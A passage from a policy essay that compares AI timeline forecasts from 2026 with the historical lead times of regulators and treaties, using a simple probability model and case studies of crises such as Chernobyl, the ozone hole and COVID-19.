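This was mostly because NASA was not really new. Officials had considered enlarging the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), giving the job to part of the military, or starting afresh, according to Space Center Houston's *This day in history*. They chose to build on NACA, which Congress had set up in 1915. On its first day NASA took over NACA's three research laboratories and two small test sites, with 8,000 employees and a budget of $100 million, according to NASA. By the end of the year it had also absorbed parts of the Army's ballistic missile agency.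 The Army had launched the first American satellite in January 1958, before NASA existed.

NASA also had an easier job in one respect, because it built and flew its own spacecraft and did not have to inspect unwilling companies or win cases against them. A government laboratory that tests AI models with their makers' consent would resemble NASA more than the FDA. If it took over a working team, it could plausibly be useful within a year or two. An agency with the power to block a model's release would also need rules that survive in court.

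### How long expertise and standards take

Regulators often rely on technical standards written by other bodies. The two main ones are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). People sometimes say that ISO and IEC took four to five years to produce their AI risk-management standard. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's International Telecommunication Union, attributes this figure to a remark by Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. He thought it was far too long. The report gives no start or end date.

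The standard is presumably ISO/IEC 23894, which came out in February 2023. ISO and IEC have worked together on AI standards since 2017, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?*, so the work cannot have taken much more than five or six years. Four to five years is therefore plausible, but it is one speaker's estimate of one case. The standard is also less ambitious than its name suggests, because it adapts an existing approach to AI. The OECD (2026) describes it as guidance for use alongside ISO 31000, a general standard on risk management.

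A second standard, ISO/IEC 27090 on security threats to AI systems, has been about as slow. Work began in 2022, and in 2026 the standard was still a final draft. In ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, a specialist blames the effort of getting everyone involved to agree. If that is right, more money would help only a little, and a smaller committee would help more. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) gives high ratings for responsiveness and expertise, but a low one for legitimacy, to a group limited to signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 statement on AI safety by ten countries and the EU. China did not sign it and may well ignore safety thresholds it had no part in setting.

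Four to five years is nearly all of a short timeline, as defined earlier. A regulator in a hurry could issue provisional rules and revise them, or adopt tests that companies and government institutes already use. Either would be quicker than waiting for an international standard, though the first version would probably contain mistakes.

### Weak demand or a limit on speed

These agencies are all famous survivors, and people who write about AI policy tend to mention them because there seems to be a lesson in each. They are therefore not a random sample. An agency that failed within a few years would be missing from such a list, and so would a dull one that opened on time and worked. The cases can show what is possible, but averaging their lead times would be meaningless.

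The case histories also leave it unclear why most of the agencies were slow to become competent. Building competence may take a certain number of years whatever governments do, or governments may not have much wanted strong agencies and would have built them sooner if they had. Fischer observes that countries with advanced nuclear industries kept the IAEA at a distance when all was well and gave it more to do when things went wrong, as they did after the Chernobyl accident. If weak demand explains most of the delay, past lead times are weak evidence of what frightened governments could do about AI.

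Sudden rises in demand show whether agencies developed slowly because demand was weak or because there is a limit on how fast they can develop. If weak demand was the obstacle, an agency should complete the remaining steps quickly once it has money and political support. If there is a speed limit, it should still take years to do its job well. A proper test would take a random sample of regulators, record the date of each step, and measure performance independently, such as through undercover tests or the share of violations that inspectors catch. It would compare agencies that had full funding and powers from the start with those that did not. It would also have to separate agencies that inherited trained staff from those that hired beginners. Otherwise, researchers would credit NASA's speed entirely to the demand Sputnik created and overlook the trained staff NASA inherited.

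Without such a study, these histories suggest that both explanations are partly right. The IAEA's rules and powers changed quickly once the great powers wanted them to, in 1963, 1970 and 1991, so the earlier delays were mostly political. The TSA had political support, money and staff within a year and still performed badly long afterwards. The FDA's review of old drugs was slow even though the law was clear, partly because it lacked experts and partly because companies resisted.

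For premise 2, this means a frightened government could probably give an AI agency a statute, a budget and a full staff in about a year. How soon the agency could judge a model competently would depend largely on whether it could recruit people who already knew how, as NASA did from NACA's laboratories. Most of the people who can test advanced AI systems today work for the companies that build them, and a smaller number work in government AI safety institutes.

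## Forecasts of AI and the odds that an institution arrives in time

An agreement that takes four years to negotiate will come in plenty of time if the point of no return is fifteen years away, and almost certainly too late if it is one year away. Forecasts made in 2026 are consistent with either timeline.

### The forecasts of 2026

The AI Futures Project is the research group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year. On 10 November 2026, six of its members, including Kokotajlo, brought their forecasts forward sharply. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) mainly forecasts when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. A company has one when it would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. All six think one will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone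 deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Until then even Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. A report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, shifted the group's views most. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up that large by November a chance of under 4%.

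They then extrapolated in several ways. Extending the recent trend in how well AI systems judge which research is worth doing gave July or September 2027. Extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028, though those reports may be too optimistic. Among the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027, but it moved later when they also required a match with a smaller speed-up in May. These results agree fairly well, but they aren't independent evidence because the methods rely heavily on the same recent acceleration. The group published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought it very unlikely that any were large enough to change the main conclusion.

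Others agreed with the direction of the change but not its full size. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Without a slowdown, Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. "Superhuman AI" can mean anything from a very good programmer to a system that beats everyone at everything, so the three-year shift is probably more informative than the date.

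The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. The institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

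The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median superforecaster also gave 80% and, on the same condition, expected it in 2047. Including the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century lowers the expert forecast to about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.

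### Why the dates differ by decades

The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) points out that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines doing all tasks but 2116 for fully automating all occupations. A superhuman AI researcher needs to do only one kind of work and needs no customers, so it would probably arrive years before AI that outperforms professionals in every office job.

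But definitions probably explain only a small part of the gap. AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks must be at least as capable as the institute's AGI. Lifland and colleagues nevertheless give such AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the expert panel's answers imply about a 20% chance of the institute's AGI by 2039. The institute's AGI must also be on sale, fairly cheap and recognised by most of the panel, but these requirements might add a few years and are unlikely to add twenty.

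The panel also answered about six months before the METR report, and would presumably give earlier dates now. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) revised their model in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and reported that their own timelines had barely moved. But the two groups' forecasts were already far apart. Ord's *Broad Timelines*, which Forethought published earlier in 2026, gives Kokotajlo's median for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks as 2030, some twenty years earlier than the panel's date for a somewhat easier milestone.

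Most of the difference therefore comes from disagreement between the two groups of forecasters. The six forecasters at the AI Futures Project work together, share a model and were already known for expecting rapid change. The institute's panel is much broader, and many of its members do not study AI progress full time. A broad panel is better protected against the shared errors of a small group, but it may also be slow to respond when a trend changes.

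Recent results favour the faster forecasters. Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI and sat on the institute's panel, scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the figure had reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and it seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem that September. In the panel's spring survey, the median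 expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a model from Anthropic.

The AI Futures Project erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. On this evidence, the actual pace has been between the two camps' forecasts and closer to the faster one. But the scores mostly cover benchmarks and revenue over a year or two. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. A forecast about AI outperforming people in every profession also depends partly on how well AI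 handles the messier parts of real jobs.

Forecasts also change faster than institutions can be built, so a government that starts building an agency based on one forecast will probably find that the forecast has changed by the time the agency opens. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces Kokotajlo's median from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 at the end of 2022, with some differences in what was being forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) collects individual forecasts and finds that people generally moved their dates later during 2025, but that everyone who updated between January and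 April 2026 moved them earlier.

### From a capability to the point of no return

An institution has to be in place before the point of no return, but most of these forecasts are of other events. Mowshowitz lists several events that people mean by "timelines", including the arrival of a capability, a physical impact, the point of no return and a visible AI takeover. Someone can expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and still think people will be able to change course for some years afterward. Mowshowitz calls passing the point of no return during 2027 a realistic possibility, but unlikely.

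In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a reason to expect a longer interval. They accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system still has to retrain its staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and reorganise its work. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, such as proofs, and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence.

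If they are right, governments have more time than the capability forecasts suggest, at least for dangers that grow as AI spreads through the economy. Their view is less reassuring about dangers that could begin inside one company, where an AI system can automate research without hospitals or ministries adopting it. Slow organisational change also affects governments. If it doubles both the time available and the time needed to build a regulator, the odds that the regulator arrives in time stay about the same. Kapoor and colleagues urge institutional reform and consider society's ability to withstand shocks the most neglected defence against AI risks.

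### A simple model

The comparison between AI forecasts and lead times is easier to see with a formula. Let T be the time from now to the point of no return, and L the lead time of the institution. Both are uncertain, and the institution arrives in time if L is less than T. Suppose both are lognormal, as Guest's forecast roughly was, so that their logarithms follow the familiar bell curve. Suppose also that T and L are independent, so that learning one would tell you nothing about the other. Then

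P(L < T) = Φ( ln(mT/mL) / √(sT² + sL²) )

Here P(L < T) is the probability that the institution arrives in time, mT and mL are the medians of T and L, and ln is the natural logarithm. The log standard deviations, sT and sL, measure how uncertain each time is in proportion to its median. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which converts a number into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(−1) is about 16%.

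The formula holds because L is less than T exactly when ln T − ln L is positive. This difference is normally distributed with mean ln(mT/mL) and variance sT² + sL², and Φ gives the chance that it is above zero. For given sT and sL, the odds depend only on the ratio of the medians, so medians of four years for T and three for L give the same odds as forty and thirty.

The following numbers are illustrative. L follows Guest's forecast of four years for a US–Chinese agreement, with a 90% interval of two to eight. The ends of the interval are half and twice the median, and 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its middle, so sL is ln 2 / 1.645, or 0.42. T has a median of three years and a 90% interval of one to nine, so sT is ln 3 / 1.645, or 0.67. This T gives about a 6% chance of passing the point of no return by the end of 2027, which suits someone with short timelines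 who agrees with Mowshowitz that such an early date is unlikely.

The ratio of the medians is 3/4, and its logarithm is −0.29. Dividing this by the square root of 0.42² + 0.67², which is 0.79, gives −0.36. Φ(−0.36) is about 0.36, so the institution has about a 36% chance of arriving in time. If T instead has a median of ten years and the same proportional spread, the chance rises to about 88%.

An agreement expected slightly after the deadline still has a reasonable chance of arriving in time, in this case 36%, because both dates are so uncertain. Comparing only the two medians, four and three, can lead people to conclude wrongly that a treaty is hopeless.

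Suppose that a crisis two years from now cuts the lead time to one year, an assumption that depends on the evidence about crises. The agreement then comes at about year three, which is the median of T in the short case, so the chance that it arrives in time is 50%. There is a 27% chance that the point of no return comes before the crisis. If it does not, the chance of success at the moment of the crisis is about 69%. If the crisis comes after one year and again cuts the lead time to a year, the chance from today is about 73%. If it comes after four years, the chance is only 22%, lower than the 36% from starting now at the normal speed.

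All these figures are conditional on serious negotiations taking place. Guest put the chance of that at 40%, given a surge of concern in both countries and a strong campaign.

| Illustrative case | Chance of arriving in time if talks are serious | Multiplied by a 40% chance of serious talks | Expected cut in risk if an agreement removes 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| T about 3 years, L about 4 | 36% | 14% | 2.9 points |
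| T about 10 years, L about 4 | 88% | 35% | 7.0 points |
| T about 3 years, crisis at year 2, agreement at year 3 | 50% | 20% | 4.0 points |

In the short case, the low chance of serious talks reduces the odds about as much as the shortage of time does. Even with unlimited time, the chance of an agreement would be only 40%. Advocates may therefore do as much good by making governments more willing to negotiate as by speeding up negotiations.

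### From odds to a choice

The last column of the table multiplies the chance of an agreement by its effect, so that governance work can be compared with other work. If an agreement in force would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, for example from 30% to 10%, a 14% chance of getting one lowers the expected risk by about 2.9 points. If everyone had to choose between working for the agreement and working inside the companies, the company work would be better only if it cut the risk by more than 2.9 points. Someone who thinks treaties achieve much less than intended can use a number smaller than 20, which lowers the 2.9-point threshold in proportion.

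The 2.9 points are the value of the whole effort, including the work of diplomats, officials, campaigners and people who would be involved anyway, not the value of adding one person. If one more researcher raises the chance of a timely agreement from 14.30% to 14.31%, that adds 0.002 points, which should be compared with what the same person would add elsewhere. A company safety programme worth only one point in total could still be the better place for the next researcher if few people work there and the company uses their results. But if hundreds of able people want to join AI companies and only a few know how to verify a limit on computing power, the next person may do more good on verification, even if the companies' work matters more overall.

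The 40% already assumes a strong campaign, which makes this harder. If the campaign raises the chance of talks from 10% to 40%, three-quarters of the agreement's value depends on it, and its organisers are doing much more good than the average participant. Nobody has good data on how much campaigns change the chance of talks.

### Where the model is too simple

T and L are not really independent, because rapid progress also raises alarm, and alarmed governments move faster. Adding this link to the formula nevertheless lowers the odds when time is short. If ln T and ln L have a correlation of 0.5 and the medians stay the same, the chance of arriving in time falls from 36% to about 31% in the short case and rises from 88% to 94% in the long case.

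This happens because alarm shortens the lead time by less than the available time has shrunk. If the point of no return is one year away, this correlation cuts the median lead time from 4 years to 2.8, still far too long. If the point of no return is nine years away, calm lengthens the median lead time to 5.7 years. Fast negotiations then coincide with slow AI progress in fewer cases, and those cases accounted for much of the 36% in the short case.

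If alarm cut the median lead time from four years to three, the chance in the short case would rise to 50%. But Guest's four-year figure already starts from a surge of concern and includes an adjustment for fear, so cutting it again because leaders will be frightened may count the same fear twice. Rapid progress can also lengthen the lead time, for instance if dangerous training comes to need so few chips that inspectors have more to look for.

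The link also affects the comparison between short and long timelines. If governments that had ten years felt less urgency and took six years to reach an agreement, their chance of finishing in time would fall from 88% to about 74%. Timelines still matter a great deal, but somewhat less than the first two rows of the table suggest.

The model's second simplification is to count an institution as either ready or useless. In practice a hotline, a duty to report large training runs or a list of chip sites can exist long before a full inspection system does. Suppose such a first stage takes a median of 1.5 years, with the same proportional spread as before, and delivers 5 of the 20 points. It then has about an 81% chance of being in time in the short case. If the other 15 points still come with the full agreement, the expected cut, allowing for the 40% chance of serious talks, rises from 2.9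 to about 3.8 points. A negotiator with little time should therefore want the useful parts of an agreement to take effect separately, unless governments would use the first stage as an excuse to stop there.

Starting earlier also matters more when time is short, up to a point. It helps most when the deadline and the completion date are close together. If work on the agreement had begun a year ago, the chance of being in time would be about 51% in the short case, a gain of 15 percentage points. With a median T of ten years, the gain would be only about 5 points, because the agreement would probably be in time anyway. With a median T of one year, the chance would rise by 8 points, from 4% to about 12%.

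A pause in AI development that moved the whole distribution of T back by a year would have the same effect as a year's head start. This is one way that action by companies and work on treaties can support each other. T therefore depends partly on what people do, which is why Lifland and colleagues attached the condition about a deliberate slowdown to their forecast.

### Planning on a distribution

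A commenter on the 2022 post by Campos and Ace thought that people should hold a probability distribution over when AGI will arrive. Given the uncertainty, the commenter thought it close to indefensible to "have" a five-year timeline, as much advice about short timelines assumes a person does. The commenter argued that moving one's median by two years changes the probability of AGI by any particular date by only a few percentage points, so it should rarely change anyone's plans.

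Whether that is right depends on how wide the distribution is. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. If the early half of that distribution is roughly lognormal, moving the median from 12 years to 14 lowers the chance of transformative AI within five years from about 21% to 17%, as the commenter expected. But two years makes a large difference for people who accept the November forecasts. With the T used above, moving the median from three years to five lowers the chance within five years from 78% to 50% and raises the odds that the agreement arrives in time from 36% to 61%.

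The commenter worried most about high-variance plays, which might do great good or great harm. The good they do if AI comes soon may not outweigh the harm they do if it doesn't. For example, suppose a bold political move would cut the risk by 5 percentage points if timelines are short but raise it by 3 points if they are long, perhaps because it uses up the public's trust. The move is worth making only if the chance of short timelines is above 37.5%. Someone who puts that chance at 50% when the evidence supports 30% will make the move and, on average, do harm. The danger grows when many people can each act alone, because the most overconfident of them is likely to act first.

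Campos agreed that large funders should keep the whole distribution of timelines in mind and fund some work that would matter only on long ones, such as building AI safety in China. But he thought optimising over a distribution was too burdensome for individuals and small organisations. He thought they should instead choose a year and aim to have solved their part of the problem by then. He still favoured taking bigger gambles, and thought funders were more cautious than they needed to be. He accepted that this was bad advice for some people, but said he gave it because he found the AI governance community too averse to risk.

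Campos's defence of accepting variance is much stronger where the losses are small and fall mainly on the people who took the risk. If a funder backs mediocre founders, the usual loss is some money and a couple of years of the founders' time. If a state races to build the most powerful AI because it expects a rival to do so, other countries suffer much of the harm, and nobody can undo the race if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

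Because the stakes are so high, some advocates of a treaty go further than Campos and set their deadline at the date when the chance of AGI reaches 10%. That deadline is a good reason to start at once, but a poor way to choose between projects. With the short-case T, the 10% date is about 15 months away. An agreement with a median lead time of four years has well under a 1% chance of meeting it, so this test would rule out the agreement even though it has a 36% chance of being in time.

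### Whether short timelines deserve most of the effort

People who assign probability to a range of AI arrival dates may still decide to focus on the early ones, because few others are preparing for them and an AI takeover may be more likely if AI comes soon. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes this. Leverage here means how much good a strategy does if a given timeline proves correct, regardless of how likely that timeline is. The note compares worlds in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

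More time lets people who work on AI safety gather money, staff and understanding before the critical period. Timing also affects how good the future would be if humanity avoided an AI takeover. A small group is more likely to seize power with AI's help if AI comes very soon, and China is more likely to lead if it comes very late. The note treats extreme concentration of power as more likely under Chinese control. Two people each estimated the chances of avoiding such failures and multiplied them together. The future was about 29% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one by one person's estimates, and about 54% more valuable by the other's. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

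Forethought concludes that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start today probably clear that bar and should focus on the short end of a two-to-ten-year range. It advises funders to look towards the longer end, because there are few ways to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year. It advises people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups or protecting public debate, to look beyond ten years.

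The numerical estimates are fragile. One estimator gave a 57% chance that people with good enough values would hold power in the 2027 scenario, and the other gave 16%. Both said that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have reversed the ranking. The reasoning about which work suits which timeline is more useful. The note predicts no binding international agreement on transformative AI if research is automated by the end of 2027, and in the simple model an agreement has only about a 0.1% chance of being finished by then. The note also predicts slower progress after automation on longer timelines, which would give governments more warning and perhaps AI assistants they could trust. People who care about safety have most influence over the leading companies on short timelines, before governments or Chinese firms take the lead. This fits what Campos and Ace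 recommended for each timeline, but it doesn't justify preparing only for the short one.

Ord reaches a similar view. Because well-informed forecasters disagree so widely, he thinks it unreasonable to be confident in any narrow range of years. Under his distribution for T, and treating transformative AI as the point of no return, an agreement with a four-year lead time would have about an 83% chance of being in time if serious talks began now. Ord warns officials against picking whichever credible date is most convenient, and against waiting until the date is clear, when only crude measures will still be possible.

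Ord thinks governments and the public do too little to prepare for AI arriving early, while people who already work on AI safety may do too little to prepare for it arriving late. New research fields, organisations and careers in government can take five years or more to produce results. If there is a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, a project that produces results after five years keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. He acknowledges that work done now may also be worth more because so few people are doing it, and that this can outweigh the risk of finishing too late.

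The shorter forecasts make slow projects harder to justify but do not rule them out. With the T of three years, a project that produces results after five years keeps about 22% of its value, so it would have to be about 4.5 times as good as the best immediate alternative, compared with only 1.25 times on Ord's own figures. Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best, so some slow projects would meet even the higher threshold. A diplomat who knows arms control well and has no particular talent for machine learning may have such a project.

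## How far crises have shortened response times

In the simple model, the chance that a US–Chinese agreement arrives in time rises from 36% to 50% if a crisis two years from now cuts the agreement's lead time to one year. That cut is an assumption, and past crises give it mixed support. Governments adopted two conventions within five months of the Chernobyl accident, but they took more than five years after the outbreak of COVID-19 to adopt one agreement, which still has no legal force.

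### How a crisis could speed up governments

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) consider binding global rules on AI close to impossible at present. They think a crisis could change that, because it makes inaction more damaging, weakens those who can block a decision and focuses leaders' attention on one issue. A finance minister who would normally reject a costly rule may accept it while banks are failing, and the banks that would normally lobby against it may be asking the same minister for a loan. A few officials or experts can also act for a while without the usual consultations. These effects fade as attention moves elsewhere and opponents regroup.

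The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of why some shocks lead to new policy and others do not, based on American health and transport policy in the 1970s. He argued that change becomes possible when officials recognise a problem, a workable solution is ready and the politics are favourable, perhaps because the public mood has shifted or a new government has taken office. A policy window is the short period when all three coincide. People who have spent years promoting a solution, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, must present it as an answer to the problem before the window closes.

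A crisis makes the problem obvious and often increases political support for action, but somebody still has to have a solution. The US Congress could pass the 1938 drug law so quickly after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths because a bill was already pending.

Kingdon's account is easier to apply afterwards than in advance. If a law passes, an analyst can nearly always find a solution that was ready and a mood that favoured it, and if it fails, the analyst can say that one of them was missing. The account also describes how one government sets its agenda, while a treaty needs favourable politics in several countries at once.

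### Six crises

The Option Space, a newsletter on AI geopolitics, used Kingdon's account to examine which past warning shots led to international agreements. The table below gives dates for its main cases and for the 2008 financial crisis, which Wilkinson and colleagues discuss.

| Shock | First agreement or new body | Time from the shock | Fuller regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline agreement, June 1963; Limited Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | 8 and 9 months | Test ban in force October 1963; a ban on all tests, adopted in 1996, is still not in force |
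| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | US industry safety body, December 1979 | 9 months | No treaty; voluntary international reviews of plants from 1982 |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Conventions on notification and assistance, September 1986 | 5 months | Both in force by February 1987; convention on reactor safety in force October 1996 |
| Ozone hole reported, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 2 years 4 months | In force January 1989, and strengthened repeatedly from 1990 |
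| Collapse of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | US bank rescue law, October 2008 | 18 days | New bank capital rules agreed between 2010 and 2017, the last of them due to apply from 2023 |
| COVID-19 emergency declared, January 2020 | Pandemic Agreement adopted, May 2025 | 5 years 4 months | Not yet open for signature in December 2026 |

The Option Space's dates mostly agree with the treaties' own, but a few are wrong. It counts 14 years from the first ozone warning in 1974 to the Montreal Protocol in 1987, but the gap was 13. It puts the full Soviet account of Chernobyl three months after the accident, though its own dates put it four months after. It says the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties entered into force in 1969, 20 years after the first proposal, but states adopted the convention that year and it entered into force in 1980. These errors don't weaken the review's argument,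 and the last correction strengthens its example of slow treaty-making.

#### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. By August 1963 they had agreed on a direct line between Washington and Moscow and, with Britain, had signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

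The treaty came nine months after the crisis, but formal talks on a test ban had begun in 1958, nearly five years before it was agreed. The talks had stalled because underground tests can look like earthquakes on a seismograph, and the two sides could not agree on how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit to check. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, the United States and Britain had proposed a draft that left out underground tests and so needed no inspectors. The Soviet Union rejected it, then accepted much the same terms a year later.

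Fear of another such crisis probably helped change Soviet minds. But the negotiators reached a treaty quickly by setting aside the hardest problem, and both countries kept testing underground for decades. The Option Space makes a good case that the early steps still mattered because they prepared the way for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the first strategic arms agreement in 1972.

#### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

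The two nuclear accidents are useful to compare because the IAEA existed during both. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a reactor partly melted down but released very little radiation. About 140,000 people left the area. A presidential commission demanded reforms, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules on training and emergency planning. Within nine months the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members' plants and compares their performance so that managers feel pressure from their peers.

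No treaty followed the accident. Foreign governments sent observers and reviewed their own plants, but the harm had stayed in the United States, and the accident revealed failures that Americans could correct by themselves. The IAEA began offering safety reviews in 1982, but only to countries that asked for them.

The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine spread fallout over much of Europe. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. No treaty obliged a state to warn its neighbours, but by the end of September 1986 the IAEA's members had adopted one convention requiring such warnings and another on helping a country after an accident.

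The drafters could draw on voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had published in the years after Three Mile Island, which covered emergency assistance and the reporting of accidents whose effects might cross a border. The Soviet Union was already a member of the IAEA, so nobody had to find a host acceptable to both sides of the Cold War. According to The Option Space, the work would probably have taken years without the agency. INPO also served as the model for an international association of nuclear operators founded after Chernobyl.

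The two conventions were also modest. They covered what governments should do after a reactor had failed, but did nothing to make failure less likely. Governments took until 1994 to negotiate a binding convention on reactor safety, which entered into force ten and a half years after the accident and relies on countries reviewing one another's reports. Chernobyl does show that a crisis can produce a treaty in months, but the ten-year figure is probably more relevant for an AI regulator.

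#### The ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. The chemical industry resisted regulation for a decade. In May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and 28 months later governments agreed in Montreal to cut CFC production.

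This was fast for an environmental treaty, but the UN Environment Programme had already been running talks for several years when the discovery of the hole was published. States had adopted a framework convention on the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before publication. That convention contained no limits on CFCs, and the Montreal Protocol added them.

The Option Space also credits DuPont, the largest producer, with having profitable substitutes ready. This slightly overstates how prepared DuPont was. It knew which chemicals might replace CFCs, and by 1986 it accepted some international limits, but it did not promise to stop making CFCs until March 1988, after the protocol. The review also lists the fund to help poorer countries comply among the solutions prepared in advance, but the fund dates from 1990. Governments had enough of a solution to start with, and they improved it afterwards.

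#### The financial crisis

Congress passed a $700 billion rescue for the banks 18 days after Lehman Brothers, a large investment bank, went bankrupt in September 2008. The House of Representatives had rejected an earlier version, and a steep fall in share prices helped change members' minds. Treasury officials had sketched the plan that April in a memo called "Break the Glass", so even this quick response used a draft that was five months old.

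Internationally, governments mostly gave more power to bodies that already existed. The G20, until then mainly a meeting of finance ministers, became the main forum for leaders. The Financial Stability Board, set up in 2009, was an enlarged version of the Financial Stability Forum. A committee of bank supervisors founded in 1974 wrote the new capital rules, known as Basel III, which require banks to fund more of their lending with shareholders' money so that losses are less likely to make a bank fail.

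The first Basel III rules came out in December 2010 and the last in December 2017. Banks had until January 2023 to meet the final part, and the United States, the EU and Britain all missed that date. Supervisors chose some of the delay because they feared that a sudden demand for capital would stop banks lending in a weak economy. The world waited more than a decade for the full protection, longer than supervisors needed to work out what to do.

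Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the success of the financial response partly to shared harm. All the major economies had failing banks at the same time, and officials understood how the failures were spreading. They add that poorer countries had little say in the rules, though the crisis had hurt them too.

#### COVID-19

The pandemic hit every country at once, killed at least seven million people and halted much of the world economy, but talks on a pandemic agreement were no quicker than usual. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) did not set up a negotiating body until December 2021. It finished its text on 16 April 2025, after 13 formal rounds, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*. The talks took three years and four months, slightly longer than the 2.9-year average for multilateral agreements in Guest's forecast.

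The May 2025 vote was 124 to none, with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva's *Nations adopt historic pledge to guard against future pandemics* (2025). The United States, which was leaving the WHO, did not take part, and its health secretary said it would not join.

The governments had also left the hardest question for a later annex. Countries that discover a dangerous pathogen are supposed to share samples and genetic data quickly, and in return they want a share of the vaccines and drugs that companies develop from this material. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports that negotiators have been unable to agree on the terms since July 2025. African governments insist that access to pathogens and access to medicines carry equal weight. Under their proposal, countries or regions would always keep the samples and data, and manufacturers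 would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO for access.

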